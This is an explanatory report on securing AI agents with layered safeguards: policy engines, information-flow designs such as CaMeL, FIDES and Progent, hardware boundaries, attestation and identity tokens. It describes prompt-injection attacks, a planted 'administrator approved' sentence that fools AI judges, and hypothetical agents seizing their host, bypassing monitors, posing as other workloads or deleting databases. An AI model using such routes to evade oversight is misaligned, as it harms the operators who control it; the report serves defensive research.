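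AI agents make it hard to ensure that the monitor always runs. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that a check outside the model is unavoidable only on the path it covers, and AWS promises enforcement only for traffic that customers route through its gateway. A policy engine that inspects tool calls can detect a request to run a script, but not necessarily what the script does. *Kairos* (2026) therefore places its monitor on the host machine, where all the agent's input and output passes, instead of relying on the actions the agent declares. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) makes every interface that can change cloud resources reject any credentials except the broker's, so an agent that bypasses the broker has no credentials those interfaces will accept.

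The running example fails the tamper-proofing condition because its policy engine and proxy share a machine with the agent. Microsoft now runs its agent's reasoning, tool execution, credential handling and network proxy separately.

Verification is the condition that most clearly separates rules from models. Researchers have proved the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, so real software can meet this condition. Nobody can verify an AI judge in that way. A judge can run on a separate machine, but its input still contains text that the agent or an attacker wrote. To test this weakness, Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, added to harmful requests a short sentence suggesting that an administrator had already approved them. This raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. A rule that compares an email's recipient with an approved list gives the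 same answer with or without such a sentence, so it adds protection that another judge of the same kind may not.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that a reference monitor can meet all three conditions and still enforce a bad policy. The paper adds that each deployment is still assumed to have closed off alternative paths.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

The checks described so far assess an action after the agent has proposed it. Other designs, including three well-known ones from 2025, limit how much an email or web page can influence which action the agent proposes.

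In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, a planning model reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted emails and web pages, but it has no tools and can only return values. An interpreter runs the program and tracks each value's capabilities, which are tags recording its sources and who may read it. The interpreter checks these tags before each tool call.

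*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the central guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but cannot add a tool call that the program doesn't contain. This stops many attacks without having to judge whether a text looks malicious. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examined 144 combinations of task and attack in a simulated bank. In 97, the attack needed a tool or file that the user's task would never involve. In the other 47, the plan already contained the necessary calls, so only checks on the data could stop the attack.

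The guarantee holds only where the data is tracked. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The coordinating agent kept this text from its own planning model but pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated it as a trusted instruction and added the outside email. Passing data between agents through a separate channel fixed the problem. Across five models, the average success rate of attacks was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channel. Part of the protection came from the models themselves, since GPT-5.5 resisted all these attacks without CaMeL. The test used a fixed set of attacks, and the researchers caution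 that stronger ones might succeed.

Garby and colleagues found smaller gaps inside a single CaMeL agent. For example, a program might start with a note that the customer is rich and change it only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the note never runs, so the interpreter does not mark the note as secret, and the agent can email it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which gives every piece of data a trust label and a secrecy label. When data from several sources mix, the result is untrusted if any source was, and only people allowed to read all the sources may read it. One rule permits a consequential action only if the data that led to it is trusted, and another permits sending data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Because a single untrusted email would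 otherwise make everything that follows untrusted, FIDES hides such data in variables that the main model can pass along without reading. A quarantined model can answer a narrow question about a variable, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, and a yes-or-no answer gives an attacker only one bit of influence.

FIDES guarantees that secret data do not flow directly to people who aren't authorized to read them. This guarantee doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the order or timing of the agent's tool calls. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. With FIDES, no attack that violated the policies succeeded.

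*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls an agent's privileges over tools and their arguments. A rule might let the agent send chat messages, but only to Alice, and any call that matches no rule fails. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether each change would allow anything new. A change that allows nothing new takes effect automatically, and any other change needs approval. This guarantees that the agent's permissions cannot expand unless a person or the system approves. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% even when the system approved every expansion automatically, and to zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion. Only 6% of changes needed approval.

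Later tests of these designs gave mixed results. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) let an attacker repeatedly rewrite its planted text after seeing which versions worked. On one small model, five defences had nearly eliminated the fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more often against all of them except Progent. A guard model trained to detect planted instructions let through none of the fixed attacks but 28% of the adaptive ones. By contrast, *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that work through a command line and found no clear gain in security from either. A plausible reason is that a command line offers a few very general tools, which leaves less structure on which to base rules.

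| Design | Test | Effect on completed tasks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES with its rules on | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | from 84% to 50%, averaged over four environments | Costa and colleagues |
| CaMeL without data rules | 112 multi-agent tasks, five models | 21.6 points lower on average, 13.4 for the two strongest models | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| CaMeL with data rules | 16 AgentDojo banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | from 66.7% without the rules to 37.5% | Garby and colleagues |
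| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | roughly unchanged | Shi and colleagues |
| Progent on a command line | four models | 64–75% fewer on three of them | *INFUSE* |

The FIDES figures are now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-4o often confused the variables, and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did better in the same study. The CaMeL results also suggest that stronger models lose less performance. The performance loss from the data rules is harder to judge, because 16 tasks leave a margin of error of more than 20 points. Part of that loss is also avoidable. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can mark specific untrusted data as acceptable, but only while it writes its plan, before it has read anything from outside. With its data rules always on, the agent completed 75% of the same banking tasks, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

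### Which policies a fixed gate can enforce

Ray considers a gate that must decide whether to allow each action before it happens and cannot undo it afterwards. Such a gate enforces a policy exactly if it stops every violation and never blocks permitted behaviour. Ray proves that this is possible only if every violation happens at some definite step and the gate can keep track of whatever it needs to recognise that step.

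A daily limit on payments to each recipient meets these requirements. The gate keeps a running total per recipient and refuses any payment that would exceed the limit, though it needs a clock that the agent cannot change. The rule "Send nothing after the user withdraws access" also meets them. The gate cannot enforce "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation", because the agent has not yet broken the rule when it makes the payment, and blocking it would also block agents that were going to confirm. The gate can't retrieve the money afterwards. A system that holds payments until the confirmation arrives could enforce the rule. *Kairos* holds back some effects in this way, such as changes to stored data, but a message to an outsider is irreversible as soon as it leaves.

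Ray also considers a policy that forbids emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. A gate can check the recipient exactly, but only a fallible judge can decide whether the text contains personal information, because that depends on what the text means. A policy engine that enforces this rule therefore has a model in its trust base, even if the rest of its logic is fixed.

Another of Ray's results bears on whether to add a model or a rule. For any fixed set of information about an action, there is a best achievable trade-off between misses and false alarms, and no combination of judges using only that information can beat it. A second judge that reads the same text can help only as far as the first falls short of that limit. A layer with different information, such as a running total or a record of where the data came from, can go beyond it. The result assumes that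 blocking one action does not change what the agent tries next, but in practice it can. When Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without a model-based gate, the gate prevented 34 attacks, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present.

Even a perfectly enforced policy permits some harmful actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. A planted instruction can make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message. Rules based on fixed text patterns also work poorly on unfamiliar kinds of action. The rule layer in Yang's study missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a domain it was not written for.

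Intent causes even more trouble. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent came from a task where the user asked it to read a file and pay as the file instructed. The attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The labels don't distinguish the two requests, because the user had delegated the decision to whatever the file contained. Ma and colleagues found the same weakness more generally, with attacks succeeding much more often when the user left the choice of action open.

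An authorised action can also be wrong when there is no attacker. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious bank transaction. The agent saw a large payment, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. This broke no rule because the agent had used only trusted data.

### What the rules rest on

A network proxy and a policy engine work differently, but their trust bases can overlap almost completely.

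| Part of the trust base | Effect on the allowlist | Effect on the policy engine |
|---|---|---|
| Rule authors | approve a pattern that covers too many sites | leave out a condition |
| Deployment pipeline | installs the agent without the proxy or the list | loads an old or empty rule file |
| Administrator account | can allow all destinations | can edit or detach the rules |
| Name resolution | can leak data or return a false address | can direct tool calls to the wrong server |
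| Host kernel | can let traffic around the proxy | can alter or stop an engine on the same machine |

Deployment mistakes can make safeguards fail open without an attacker, and may leave little trace. GitLab's coding agent runs in a sandbox that limits network and file access, but the sandbox applies automatically only when the customer uses a compatible system image, according to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*. Agent Assembly's proxy does no filtering when its allowlist is empty, so losing that setting changes the default from deny to allow.

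The administrator account offers a more direct way around the network controls. Microsoft's cloud operations agent has unrestricted network access by default, and Microsoft's *Network integration* explains that customers can switch network modes while the agent is running. Microsoft's *Configure Network Controls* states that setting up these controls requires a special administrator role. An agent or intruder that obtains this role doesn't need to find a flaw in the proxy. If the same person also administers the policy engine, the administrator's account is a single-member cut set, meaning that compromising it alone can disable both layers.

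The kernel and name resolution are easier to separate. A policy engine on a separate machine from the agent keeps working after the agent takes over its own machine's kernel. If the engine also accepts tool calls only over connections that verify both sides' certificates, a false address alone will not get a call past it.

### When an AI system writes the rules

Companies increasingly let models write the rules. In March 2026, AWS announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* that customers could describe a policy in ordinary language and have the service convert it to Cedar. The engine still applies the converted policy deterministically, but its trust base now includes the model that converted it.

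*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a baseline in which a language model writes each policy in a single attempt. Of the policies meant to deny an action, 62.5% were wrong, often because they contained no working rule against it. When a permission depended on who owned a record, the model left out that condition 60% of the time. In one typical error, a rule about "the assigned nurse" became a rule about every nurse. Such policies pass a syntax check and run normally, so nothing alerts the company to the mistake. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) also reports that even leading models often write policies that violate the intended permissions.

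People make similar mistakes. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that even simple hand-written policies are hard to check. The difference for layered safeguards is that a human author's oversights have no particular connection to an AI judge's blind spots, unless both work from the same incomplete policy text. If one model both writes the rules and serves as the judge, the same misreading of the company's policy can affect both layers. How often this happens is an open question, and answering it would require testing AI-written rules together with a judge built on the same model.

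Tests written by a model may not reveal the problem. *Reparo* (2026) measures how often AI-written policies agree with expected decisions that models generated separately. High agreement suggests few slips, but if both models misunderstand a requirement in the same way, they will agree on the wrong decision.

Rules written by the same model that runs the agent can still be partly independent of it, depending on when the model writes them and what it reads first. In Progent's main experiments, GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the rules. It wrote the initial rules from only the user's request, before any planted text could reach it, and those rules alone cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%. They worked despite the shared model because the attacks relied on text that GPT-4o had not seen when it wrote them. Sharing a model would matter more if the model misunderstood the request,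 since the agent and its rules could then both be wrong.

Rules that a model revises during a task are more vulnerable. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text in a tool's output may lead Progent's updates to loosen the restrictions. The solver in Progent's revised version catches every such change, but it compares the new rules only with the old ones, so it cannot detect that the initial rules were too broad. Much of the benefit is also lost if updates are approved automatically, because the solver's warning then has no effect.

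A solver can do more if people give it something independent to check against, such as a short list of actions that no policy may ever permit. A rule like "No agent may delete a production database" is easy to write, and a solver can test thousands of AI-written rules against it. Ray shows that this works only if the rule language is simple enough. If rules can raise and lower two counters and test them for zero, no program can always determine whether a policy will ever block anything. Ray also describes a restricted language that makes this question decidable and still covers spending limits, quotas and withdrawn access. Such a check would find a policy that can never block anything, but not one that admits every nurse.

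Littlewood and Rushby argue for estimating the risk that both layers fail by multiplying the judge's miss rate by the chance that the simple layer has a flaw. AI-written rules also weaken this argument. If the same model wrote the rules and judges the actions, evidence that it misunderstood the policy lowers confidence in both layers, and the product understates the risk. A person can restore the separation for specific actions by listing them as forbidden without consulting the model, then using a solver to check that the rules block them.

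## What hardware boundaries and external identity providers rest on

A solver can prove that a set of rules forbids deleting a production database, but the rules stop working once an agent takes over the machine that applies them, as it could in the running example. Two kinds of protection can survive such a takeover, though each has its own trust base. One is a boundary that separates the agent from its safeguards. The other is an outside identity provider whose approval the agent needs before databases and other services will respond to it.

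### Six boundaries, from weaker to stronger

Suppose planted text completely controls the coding agent, which can run any program on its side of the boundary, while the policy engine is on the other side.

| Boundary | How it separates the two | What the agent still cannot do | What the company has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | one shared kernel shows each program only its own files and processes | read the engine's files or stop its process | the entire shared kernel, the container software and its settings |
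| Virtual machine | each machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor divides the hardware among them | read or change the engine's memory, even with full control of its own kernel | the hypervisor, its simulated devices and the cloud account's administrators |
| Confidential virtual machine | the processor also encrypts the engine's memory | read the engine's keys, even with control of the hypervisor | the processor, its firmware, the manufacturer's keys and everyone who can touch the server |
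| Separate machine | the engine has its own processor and memory | do anything to the engine except send it network messages | the engine's network software, remote-management tools and administrators |
| One-way link | the hardware carries data in one direction only | get a reply through the link | correct installation, the receiving software and the absence of any other path |
| Physical disconnection | no link exists | exchange any data unless a person carries it | the people who carry data across |

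Containers start quickly and use few resources, so they are popular for coding agents. But every container on a machine sends its requests to the same kernel, through several hundred kinds of system call. A flaw in the code behind one of those calls can give the agent control of the kernel and therefore of every other container. Careless settings can give it the same control even when the kernel code has no flaw. For example, some teams let a coding agent command the container software directly so that it can build and test programs. Such an agent can usually start a new container with the host's entire disk attached.

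A hypervisor gives an attacker fewer ways in than a full kernel. In the running example, however, the agent and five of its safeguards share the company's virtual machine, so the hypervisor separates them only from other customers' machines. Moving the policy engine to a second virtual machine would put the hypervisor's boundary between it and the agent. An administrator could still copy, alter or delete that second machine through the cloud provider's console.

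Confidential virtual machines are designed to protect a customer's work from the cloud operator. Running the agent inside one hides its work from the operator but doesn't restrict the agent. These machines help against the agent only if the company puts the policy engine or its keys inside one. Even then, an agent that controls the hypervisor can switch the engine off, so the tools must refuse any call the engine hasn't approved.

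Running the policy engine on a separate physical machine from the agent removes the hypervisor from their shared trust base and prevents secrets from leaking through shared parts of a processor. However, most servers contain a small extra computer that lets staff restart them or reinstall their software remotely. If both servers are on the same management network, an agent that reaches that network may be able to reinstall the policy engine.

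A one-way link, or data diode, is often an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. The company could use one to send the agent's logs to a recording machine. The agent could still send false entries, or a malformed entry that exploits a flaw in the recorder, but it could not use the link to read the stored logs or find out whether its attack had worked. A link pointing the other way would let data in without letting secrets out through it. Neither direction suits the agent's main work, because almost every internet request needs a reply.

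Physical disconnection suits things that people rarely need, such as backups and master keys. The agent cannot delete a backup disk on a shelf, although it may have corrupted the data before staff made the copy. The agent can also act indirectly on a disconnected machine if engineers carry over code that it wrote and run it there.

### How attestation works

A service that hands out keys over a network has no direct way to tell the real policy engine from a copy that the agent has altered. Attestation addresses this with a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running on it. The details vary between manufacturers, but a typical exchange has six steps:

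1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each processor and issues a certificate for a signing key that depends on that secret.
2. When the protected machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes.
3. The key service sends a fresh random number, so that an old report cannot serve as an answer.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the fingerprint, the random number, its firmware version and a public key that the protected machine has just created.
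5. The key service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, rejects firmware with known flaws and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved software.
6. If every check passes, the service encrypts the secret with the new public key, so that only the protected machine can read it.

Suppose the policy engine needs such a secret to sign its approvals, and the company's tools reject any call without a signed approval. An agent that controls the host can start an altered engine, but that engine has a different fingerprint, so it never receives the secret.

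Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes attestation as evidence that the hardware ran the code the customer wanted. But a policy engine with a serious flaw still produces a valid fingerprint, and the key service will accept it if the company approved that version. The fingerprint also usually describes the software at startup, so if an attacker takes over the engine an hour later, a new attestation report may look exactly the same. If the engine loads its rules after starting, the fingerprint may not cover them, so an engine with an empty rule file can pass.

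The same limits apply to an AI judge. A fingerprint can cover the judge's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, but it would not reveal the judge's miss rate. If the provider had offered attestation, a fingerprint could have exposed the unrequested model versions in Yang's study.

Attestation also adds the list of approved fingerprints to the trust base. Companies often have their software release system update this list automatically. If the coding agent can change the policy engine's source code and nobody else reviews the change, the release system will add the altered engine's fingerprint to the list, and the altered engine will pass every later attestation.

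### Physical access and attestation keys

In 2025, three laboratory attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, showed how much attestation depends on who has physical access to the hardware. In each, researchers placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory. According to the company's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Battering RAM and WireTap worked on an older generation of Intel's server processors with DDR4 memory. With the TEE.fail attack, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University then extended WireTap to servers with newer DDR5 memory.

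The Hacker News (2025) reported that the TEE.fail attack used equipment costing less than $1,000 to recover secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that verifiers still classed as trusted. The researchers also used such keys to defeat Nvidia's equivalent protection for AI chips, so that an AI workload could run unprotected while appearing protected. The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

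Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign false reports for software on any machine, even one with no protection. A key service that accepts any genuine processor from the manufacturer will then release secrets to an impostor, even if nobody has touched the company's own servers. One extracted key can undermine many layers that rely on the same kind of attestation. A company can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from particular processors in buildings whose security it trusts, but this adds the buildings' staff and the inventory of processors to the trust base.

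Intel's notice says that such physical attacks are still outside the scope of its protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says that AMD does not plan to provide mitigations. A coding agent with only software access cannot insert a device into a server, so these attacks are more of a threat from dishonest staff, thieves and people working with an agent. They matter most to a company that uses confidential computing because it does not trust whoever holds the hardware.

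### How a program gets a token

An identity provider also needs evidence of who is requesting access. People can use passwords and security keys, but a program that starts and stops hundreds of times a day cannot safely depend on a password stored in a file. Engineers call such a running program a workload. The main US standards effort for AI agents is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists existing standards that could be applied to agents, including SPIFFE, a framework for giving workloads cryptographic identities, and OAuth, which governs the tokens that programs use to gain access.

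With SPIRE, a widely used implementation of SPIFFE, the host machine first proves its identity to a central server, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider. When the coding agent starts, it requests an identity from a small SPIRE program on the same host. That program uses the kernel to identify the calling process, checks the result against entries an administrator has registered, and passes on a short-lived certificate naming the workload.

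The SPIRE program relies on the host's kernel, so an agent that controls the kernel can pose as any workload registered on that host, but not as one registered only on other hosts. If the policy engine runs on the same host, the agent can also obtain the policy engine's identity. The number of identities at risk therefore depends on which programs the company runs on the same host.

The coding agent then presents its certificate to an authorization server and requests an access token. A well-designed token might allow it to propose changes to one code repository, on behalf of one named engineer, for ten minutes. The authorization server signs the token so that any change to these terms can be detected.

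The repository's server then checks the signature with the provider's public key. It also checks that the token came from the right provider, is meant for this service, has not expired and permits the requested action. Many systems can make all these checks without contacting the provider again. This is fast, but a cancelled token may keep working until it expires.

Suppose the company discovers at 10:05 that someone has taken over the agent, and it immediately disables the agent's identity. A token issued at 10:04 still works until 10:14 if it lasts ten minutes, or until 18:04 if it lasts eight hours. To end access sooner, the repository's server must check each token with the provider or receive a message when the provider withdraws one. The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile is a standard format for such messages. Booth and colleagues also list SCIM, a standard that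 can remove an agent's identity from many systems but does not check tokens.

Short token lifetimes make a company more dependent on its identity provider. If the provider stops working at 10:05, agents with ten-minute tokens lose access by 10:15 because they cannot renew them. This means the provider fails closed, but operators who extend token lifetimes to avoid such interruptions give an intruder more time.

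### What an external provider can and cannot prevent

The main benefit of an external identity provider is that the agent's host cannot grant itself access. Even if the coding agent takes over its virtual machine, stops the guard model and rewrites the policy engine's rules, the production database will still reject it unless the provider issues a suitable token. The agent lacks the key needed to forge one. A second AI judge on the same machine would not offer this protection, because the agent could stop it too.

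The provider's decision also doesn't depend on how persuasive the conversation is. A planted sentence claiming that an administrator approved a deletion may mislead a judge, as Ray found, but it doesn't add a permission to the provider's records. This holds only if no AI model decides which permissions to add.

An agent can still misuse a valid token, for example by deleting the production database by mistake. A token limited to the named test database would prevent this error, but someone has to choose that limit before the agent acts. If the agent chooses its own limits, the identity provider can only confirm that they fall within the agent's role. Planted text could then make the agent request the broadest token its role permits.

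Booth and colleagues leave open how a company can give an agent the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how to assess the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. An engineer might have permission to read each source, and each token would be valid, yet the combined data could reveal something the engineer should not know.

A token can also hide who acted. If an agent borrows an engineer's account, the database's logs show the engineer deleting the data, and an anomaly detector cannot easily distinguish the agent's actions from the engineer's. Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agents from people and to record which person authorised the agent. A token can identify both the agent and that person, which also lets the company withdraw the agent's access without locking out the engineer.

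Access tokens can also be stolen, and an ordinary one works for anyone who holds it. Some systems tie each token to a private key, so a token copied from a log is useless without that key. If the key is in a hardware chip that never releases it, the agent cannot copy the key either. But an agent that controls the host can keep using the chip to sign requests until someone cuts off the agent's access.

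NIST has not finished its guidance for agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper. In a post based on some of those comments, NIST notes that many of the risky practices have troubled identity systems for decades. The planned project concentrates on agents inside companies and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

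### The identity provider's trust base

Because many services obey the provider's tokens, a failure inside the provider can reach all of them. Four parts of its trust base deserve particular attention:

- **Signing keys.** Anyone who copies a signing key can create tokens that services will accept, without the provider issuing anything. Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* quotes Galluzzo, a co-author of NIST's concept paper, warning that a compromised key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with. A hardware device can prevent copying, but an intruder who controls the provider's software may still be able to make the device sign.
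- **Recovery procedures.** Companies need a way to restore access when administrators lose their security keys. An emergency account or a call to a help desk may bypass the usual checks. If the provider emails reset links to a mailbox that the coding agent can read, the agent may be able to take over an administrator's account.
- **Administrators.** They can register a new workload, expand a role or tell the provider to trust another issuer. None of these changes requires a flaw in the cryptography, and every token issued afterwards passes the normal checks.
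- **Logs.** The provider's logs record which tokens it issued, while each service's logs record which tokens it accepted. Comparing them can expose a forged token that has no record of being issued, but only if an intruder cannot edit both. Logs can also leak access if software carelessly copies whole tokens into them.

Companies can fail at several of these points at once. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft NIST report by Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), covers these points for government agencies and cloud services. According to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*, it warns of continuing weaknesses in how organisations protect, check and revoke tokens.

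In the running example, anyone with the shared administrator account can change the identity provider's settings and have it issue tokens. Giving the provider its own administrators, recovery procedure and log storage would remove this single point of failure. Buying the service from another vendor would leave it in place if the same account still administered the provider.

### A capable model as a common cause

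Most of the boundaries in the table depend on software, even though they look quite different, so a model that is good at finding software flaws makes several of them more likely to fail together.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a model has little ability to break out, in which case each boundary fails 0.1% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is highly capable, in which case each fails 30% of the time. On average, a boundary fails about 6.1% of the time, and multiplying the averages gives a 0.37% chance that two boundaries both fail. The real figure is 1.8%, about five times as high, even though the boundaries fail independently once the model's ability is known. With three boundaries, the real figure is 0.54%, about 24 times what multiplication gives. The percentages are invented, but multiplication underestimates the risk because the model's ability is uncertain.

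An experiment published in December 2026 shows how quickly that skill can change. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than those in the institute's earlier tests and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A company that had tested its defences only against the older model could have concluded that they were reliable.

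The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). At that price, an attacker could afford many attempts with different approaches.

The result does not show that the models can cross every boundary in the table. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against harmful cyber work, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching or responding. The network contained no cloud systems, so the test provides little evidence about the boundary between two customers' virtual machines. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. That error makes the test less like an outsider's break-in and more like the case of a company's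 own coding agent, which starts inside the network.

Some boundaries depend much less on the attacker's skill. Even a skilled programmer can't send a signal backwards through an optical fibre that has no light source at the receiving end. A capable agent would have to find another path, mislead a person or exploit the receiving software. Digital signatures are also hard to forge by exploiting ordinary software flaws, if the cryptography is sound and the signing key is safe. But the software that checks the signature may contain a flaw, as may a hypervisor or a container's kernel.

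### Formal verification as a reply

Formal verification can remove some of those flaws before an attacker finds them. Engineers write a precise statement of what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the program does it for every input the statement covers, including inputs that no tester or attacker has thought of. A small proof-checking program confirms each step of the proof.

Formal verification has seen limited use because it takes so much work. Verifying the seL4 kernel, which has only about 10,000 lines of code, originally took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its Claude models had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Advances in AI that make attacks easier can therefore also make it easier to rule those attacks out.

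Claude proved that 239 test programs built from the libraries exit normally, without crashing or making a memory error, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs assume inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. If the network proxy used one of these libraries to read incoming data, such a proof could rule out some ways of taking over the proxy. It would not show that the proxy enforces the allowlist, or that the allowlist contains the right destinations.

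Other projects have proved properties closer to what a boundary needs. AWS has verified a small part of its hypervisor that controls access to each virtual machine's memory, processor state and devices. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs establish that no one can read or modify a machine's private data without authority. They cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine on servers that use AWS's Graviton5 processors. The rest of the hypervisor has to reach customers' data through the verified part, so a flaw elsewhere should not expose it.

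Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs for the seL4 kernel, completed the proof of isolation on the 64-bit Arm processor design in August 2026. The proof shows that one application cannot alter another or learn its information without permission. The policy engine and the agent could run as separate applications on such a kernel. If the agent took over its own application, it still could not exploit the kinds of kernel flaw that the proof rules out.

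These guarantees depend on assumptions. Saidi's include the correct behaviour of the hardware and of the compiler, which turns source code into instructions for the processor. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) removed the compiler from their trust base by proving properties of the finished machine code. Their AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for the encryption library used by the messaging service Signal. A checker automatically verifies the proof, so people don't have to trust the agents that wrote it. The result depends instead on the correctness of about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the required properties.

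Mistakes are most likely to survive in those trusted lines. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right properties and assumptions. A proof can show that a policy engine applies its rules exactly, even if nobody wrote a rule about production databases. For the Signal proofs, people guided the model that wrote the specification, and the checker accepted proofs only against an approved version.

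In Littlewood and Rushby's bound, verification lowers pB, the chance that the simple layer has a flaw. A more capable agent cannot make a correct proof false. Verification does less to reduce C, the allowance for anything that undermines both layers. Two verified programs on the same processor can both fail if a hardware flaw violates the assumptions behind their proofs. A proof about the hypervisor also offers no protection if the agent persuades the help desk to reset an administrator's password.

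## Experiments on independently written programs and detectors

N-version programming is an alternative to proving one program free of flaws. Several teams write the program separately, in the hope that their versions will have different flaws. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. With only two versions, a disagreement can trigger a safe response. Swedish State Railways used such a pair around Gothenburg, where signals turned red if the two programs gave different results. Programs like these are a good test of the product rule because researchers can run them on a million inputs and count how often they fail together.

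### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the best-known experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program from one specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

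The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on about 1%. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not after a computer rounds the numbers. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of this mistake, but two or more of them failed together on only eight inputs. Another shared mistake caused failures that overlapped far more. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one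 student forgot the 180-degree case. One of their programs failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which another failed.

Separating the students geographically did not prevent joint failures between programs from different universities. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task were hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers. This fits the theory that some inputs are hard for everyone.

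### The dispute over the result

Supporters of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, argued that the students in the experiment had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that UCLA's own experiments had produced few identical faults. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a more formal process with explicit requirements for diversity and rules for isolating the teams.

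In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had isolated the programmers just as UCLA had. They also argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measurement, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A test of independence has to count joint failures, and they found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had done this. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later counted joint failures in programs developed by a method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson added that UCLA's stricter process could reduce diversity, because its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams less room to differ.

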